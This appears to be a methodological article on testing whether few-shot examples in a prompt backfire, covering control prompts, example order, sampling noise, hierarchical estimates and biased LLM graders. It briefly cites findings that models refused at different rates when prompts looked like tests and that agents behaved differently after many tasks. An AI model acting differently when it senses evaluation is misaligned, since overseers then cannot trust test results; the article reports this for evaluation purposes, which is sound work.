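Suppose the firm that wants its assistant to admit ignorance finds that its five examples reduce how often the assistant does so from 40% to 25% (both figures are invented). Testing four more versions of the prompt would narrow down the cause.

| Version | What the prompt contains | Rate of admitting ignorance | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | The finished prompt without demonstrations | 40% | The starting rate |
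| The examples | The five demonstrations | 25% | The signed effect, against no examples |
| Reversed answers | The same questions, answered with confident bluffs | 23% | The answers, against the real examples |
| Neutral text | An encyclopaedia passage of the same length | 39% | Prompt length, against no examples |
| Same format, other content | Five exchanges of the same length about parking and opening hours | 27% | The layout, against neutral text |
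| Documents | The five replies, quoted as reference material | 41% | Continuation framing, against the real examples |

Here the neutral text does almost no harm, so prompt length isn't the problem. Honest replies and bluffs give nearly the same rate, so what the replies say has little effect. Exchanges about parking do almost as much harm as the real demonstrations, which suggests that the layout is the cause. Perhaps the model copies the two-sentence length of the replies and so leaves out its doubts. The firm should try longer replies before it looks for better questions.

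If the bluffs had raised the rate above 40%, contrast would be a likely cause, because the model would be moving away from whatever the examples showed. If the firm's own questions had done harm however it answered them, and the questions about parking had done none, the firm would have reason to suspect its choice of questions. For a sorting task, a tester can shuffle the labels among the examples instead of reversing them. Shuffling wouldn't help the firm, because all five replies admit ignorance.

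Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, used several of these controls on film reviews. They added a negation to reviews, as in "I can't say this film is wonderful", and changed the labels so that they were still correct. When all 32 examples were negated, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", reduced accuracy only mildly, so most of the drop came from the negated sentences and little from the disrupted format. Neither treatment had much effect on the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models.

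The neutral text needs to be chosen carefully. Ovcharov used random text and acknowledges that it differs from real examples in vocabulary and sentence structure as well as content. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which studied refusals in long contexts, used both random words and an unrelated story about a trip to New York, and the story is closer to what a real prompt contains.

The controls often only partly isolate the cause of an effect. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, examples from a different set of counting problems and examples without their question text each produced part of the gain that the proper examples did. The document version also changes several things at once, and separating their effects would take something like Liu and colleagues' format ladder.

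### Doses, draws and the finished prompt

The firm should also measure how performance changes with the number of examples, perhaps using 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If performance dips at first and then recovers, the firm should use more examples. If it improves at first but later becomes worse than with no examples, the firm should use fewer or different ones. Each size should be tested with several independently chosen sets, because with only one, a fall at 16 examples might come from the number of examples or from something odd about the last eight.

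The order of the examples also needs testing. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. On average, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points when the set changed and 2.0 when only the order changed. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. The orders that did best on one sample of questions also did nearly best on new questions from the same dataset, so the differences weren't just noise. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another.

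If the firm has already settled on five demonstrations in a fixed order, it should test exactly those. Testing other sets written in the same way would help show whether such examples tend to backfire, which matters if the firm expects to rewrite its demonstrations or if its software picks new ones for each request.

Every version tested should include the exact system prompt that the firm will use, because examples that help on their own can do harm alongside a written rule. The layout should also match, including where the examples appear. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) compares placing them at the start or end of the system prompt and at the start or end of the user's message.

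Small changes in wording can also hide the effect a tester wants to measure. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models under five personas, and reworded parts of the prompt without changing their meaning. For many questions, the rewording explained more of the variation in the answers than the personas did. A tester should therefore try a few equivalent wordings of each question. The questions should also look like real requests. In a pilot with 20 items, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models refused at different rates when prompts were framed as a test than when they were neutral.

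Finally, the firm needs questions on topics its examples don't cover, to catch off-target effects such as a new habit of apologising. It should choose these questions before it sees any results. Liu and colleagues judged from the wording alone which questions were unrelated to their examples, so they couldn't favour the ones that showed an effect.

### Reversals that are only chance

Suppose the firm asks each question ten times with the examples and ten times without them. If the examples do nothing and the true rate is 50%, the two counts will still usually differ. The chance of a tie is

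C(20,10) / 2²⁰ = 184,756 / 1,048,576 ≈ 17.6%

The other 82.4% splits evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses. About 41% of the questions will therefore look reversed, although none is.

More samples help slowly. With n answers per condition and a rate near 50%, the standard error of the gap on one question is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

With n = 100 answers per condition, the standard error of the gap is 7.1 points. A gap must exceed 1.96 times that, about 14 points, to be significant at the 95% level. A true fall of exactly 14 points would pass this threshold only about half the time. Detecting a five-point gap on one question would take about 770 answers per condition. A tester who checks 100 questions should expect two or three significant reversals by chance.

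The average gap across questions is much easier to measure than the gap on a single question. With 100 questions and ten answers per question in each condition, the average gap has a standard error of 2.2 points from sampling noise. A small test can therefore show that a set of examples backfires overall, but it gives almost no information about which questions are responsible.

### The true share of reversals

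In the earlier example, 100 questions start at 50%, and the demonstrations raise 70 of them by 20 points and lower the other 30 by 20. With ten answers per condition, about 31 questions would look reversed, which is close to the true 30 only because missed reversals and false ones roughly cancel out. If the demonstrations had no effect, even more questions would look reversed, about 41.

The tester can use held-out samples to tell these cases apart. They use the first ten answers per condition to pick the questions that look reversed, then collect ten new answers per condition for those questions. If the demonstrations do nothing, the new gaps will average about zero. In the example with 30 true reversals, they would average about −9 points, with a margin of roughly 7.5 points either way. The new answers show that real reversals exist but don't directly measure their share.

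A hierarchical model can estimate it. The model treats each question's true effect as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and treats the observed gap as that effect plus sampling noise. Because the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up, so

τ² = variance of the observed gaps − average sampling variance

In the example, the observed gaps would have a variance of about 796 (in squared percentage points), of which sampling noise accounts for 460. That leaves 336, so τ is about 18.3 points. The average effect is +8, and the share of the bell curve below zero is

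Φ(−μ/τ) = Φ(−8/18.3) ≈ 33%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true share was 30%, so the estimate is good even though the real effects took only two values and didn't follow a bell curve. It won't always be this good. If the examples do nothing, the estimate of τ should be near zero, but with 100 questions chance could easily leave an apparent spread of 8 points. The share below zero also counts effects too small to matter, so the share below −5 or −10 points is more useful.

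The same model gives a better estimate for each question by pulling noisy results towards the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) sets out the formula for a similar problem, in which researchers measure accuracy for many small groups of people:

estimate = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (observed gap − μ)

where σ² is the sampling variance. For a question with an observed gap of −20 points, this gives 8 + 0.42 × (−28), or about −4 points. The chance that the question is truly reversed is only about 61%.

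For rates near 0% or 100%, modelling the counts directly works better than using a bell curve. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method of this general kind that groups repeated answers by question, shares information between questions, and stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough. A tester with only ten answers per question could use it to direct further samples to the questions that need them most.

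### Grouping by question and by draw

Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, as do answers produced with the same set of examples. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which count each group of such answers as one observation if they always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated.

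Liu and colleagues found a 30-point difference between financial demonstrations and documents, based on 640 replies per condition from ten draws and 64 questions. If all the replies were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 26 to 34 points. They instead resampled whole questions and whole draws, which gave an interval of 20 to 41 points, almost three times as wide.

Generating more answers per set of demonstrations can't make up for testing too few sets. Say the firm draws five sets and measures their signed effects almost perfectly, at +12, +9, +6, +3 and −15 points. The average is +3, but the 95% interval for the average effect of all such sets runs from about −10 to +16, and only testing more sets would narrow it. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to generate one answer per question from each of ten sets, as Liu and colleagues did, than ten answers per question from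 one set.

A simple check is to count how many draws point in each direction. If the examples had no effect, all ten draws would point in the same direction only twice in 1,024 times. With five draws, this would happen one time in 16, so even a unanimous result wouldn't reach the 95% level, and the test needs at least six draws.

Clustered standard errors are also too small when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns of this for benchmarks whose problems come from two to ten sources. With only one source of each kind, the problems alone can't show how much sources differ, just as a test with one draw can't show how much draws differ. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points and proposes a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

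### When the grader makes different mistakes

A firm with thousands of replies will probably use another model to judge them. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real admissions of ignorance that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly rejects. If the true rate is θ, the grader reports

reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the true rate of admissions is 40% with and without the examples. The grader detects 90% of admissions without the examples but only 70% with them, because the examples make the replies shorter. Its specificity is 95% in both cases. The measured rate is then 39% without the examples and 31% with them, so the examples appear to backfire by eight points even though the true rate is unchanged.

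*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a sample that people have labelled, then solving for the true rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction correctly gives 40% for both versions of the prompt if the firm estimates the error rates separately for each. But if it applies the rates from the no-example version to both, the corrected figures are 40% and about 31%, and the false backfire grows to more than nine points.

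The same shortcut caused a much larger error in a real comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two graders' scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind. With separate error rates, the formula gave intervals too wide to be useful. A different correction, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler compared models rather than prompts, but the same problem can arise when comparing prompts, because examples change the replies being graded.

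In Liu and colleagues' second human check, every misaligned reply that the grader had missed came from a condition designed to produce misalignment. Such errors would make a harmful prompt look safer than it is.

Error rates measured on a different mix of cases also mislead. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected figures came out above 100% because the error rates used to correct them were measured on a harder mix of questions. The firm should therefore have people label a random sample of replies from each version without knowing which version produced each reply. The samples can't be tiny. If 100 labelled replies include 40 real admissions, a sensitivity estimate of 90% is only accurate to within about nine points either way.

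### Scoring and choosing individual examples

Once the firm knows that its set does harm, it may want to find the example responsible. The obvious method is to remove one at a time. Qiu and colleagues define an example's usefulness as

error rate without the example − error rate with it

so a negative value marks a harmful example. This can mislead when two examples are nearly identical. Removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both look harmless even if together they cause the backfire.

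Testing random combinations avoids this problem. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) did this for a robot that follows demonstrations. It drew 60 random sets of five demonstrations from a pool of 20 and ran each set ten times, then used a regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. Every run helps to score all 20 demonstrations, but the scores are still rough. Each demonstration appears in about 15 sets, or 150 runs, and is absent from the other 450. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on its effect is at least nine percentage points, so only strong influences would stand out.

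Other recent tools cost less but measure something slightly different:

- *TICDA* (2026), for models that make predictions from tables of data, estimates each example's influence from a simpler approximation of the model. A tester can then drop the examples that score worst on a validation set.
- *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) measures how much one example reduces the difficulty of other instructions. A negative score marks a harmful example.
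- *TraceICL* (2026) measures how far the output shifts when an example is removed, and penalises near-duplicates. The score has no sign, so a very harmful example can rank as highly as a very useful one.
- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) traces a reply to the parts of the context that influenced it, which could suggest what to remove first.

The raw amount of attention a model gives its examples is a poor guide to how much they help. Across the models in Ovcharov's study, the two had essentially no correlation on the news task (r = 0.02).

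A developer can also try to choose good examples from the start. An early method, PICLe, applied the Bayesian account of in-context learning directly. By Bayes' rule, a statement x is evidence for a persona in proportion to

p(x | persona) / p(x)

*PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) estimated the numerator of this ratio with a copy of the model fine-tuned on statements about the persona, and the denominator with the original model. It then used the three statements with the highest ratio as examples. Averaged over 99 personas, Llama-2-7B gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time without examples, 79.7% with three random ones and 88.1% with PICLe's choice. With the statements to which the original model assigned the highest probability, the figure was only 71.8%, so typical statements made worse examples than random ones.

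Much of PICLe's advantage came from avoiding statements that the persona would reject. When Choi and Li removed those statements from the pool, choosing examples at random reached 91.5% and PICLe reached 93.1%. In the same experiment, telling the model to adopt the persona by name lowered the rate from 65.5% to 53.9%.

PICLe wouldn't protect the firm from its medical examples. A model fine-tuned on a pool of medical questions would learn the subject as well as the candour, and PICLe's ratio might favour the most medical examples. Choosing varied examples is a better safeguard. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) selects varied examples and tests each set of three in all six possible orders. On two of its datasets, the varied examples gave the highest median score and the smallest spread between orders.

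However the firm chooses its examples, the final test needs new questions. If the firm compares 20 equally good sets on 100 questions, with ten answers per question, the top set will score about three percentage points above average by luck.

### What the tests miss

A good result applies to the model the firm tested. Providers can change a model without changing its name, which is why Liu and colleagues recorded the date and raw output of each run. The firm should keep its questions and repeat at least the comparison with and without examples after every update. Examples that used to help may do harm once a model behaves well without them.

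Most such tests also put a single question straight after the examples. In a long conversation, the examples get further from the current question and the assistant's own replies accumulate, so the replies may start to act as examples too. Agents in the safety experiments behaved differently after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start. The firm could place its test questions at the 1st, 20th and 50th turns, with and without the examples, but it can't try every conversation that might come before them.

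If none of 300 test answers shows a particular failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million answers. That limit holds only if users ask the same kinds of question as the testers. A set of examples that works on questions about tax and medicine may backfire when a customer writes in another language, pastes in a long contract or deliberately tries to make the assistant bluff.
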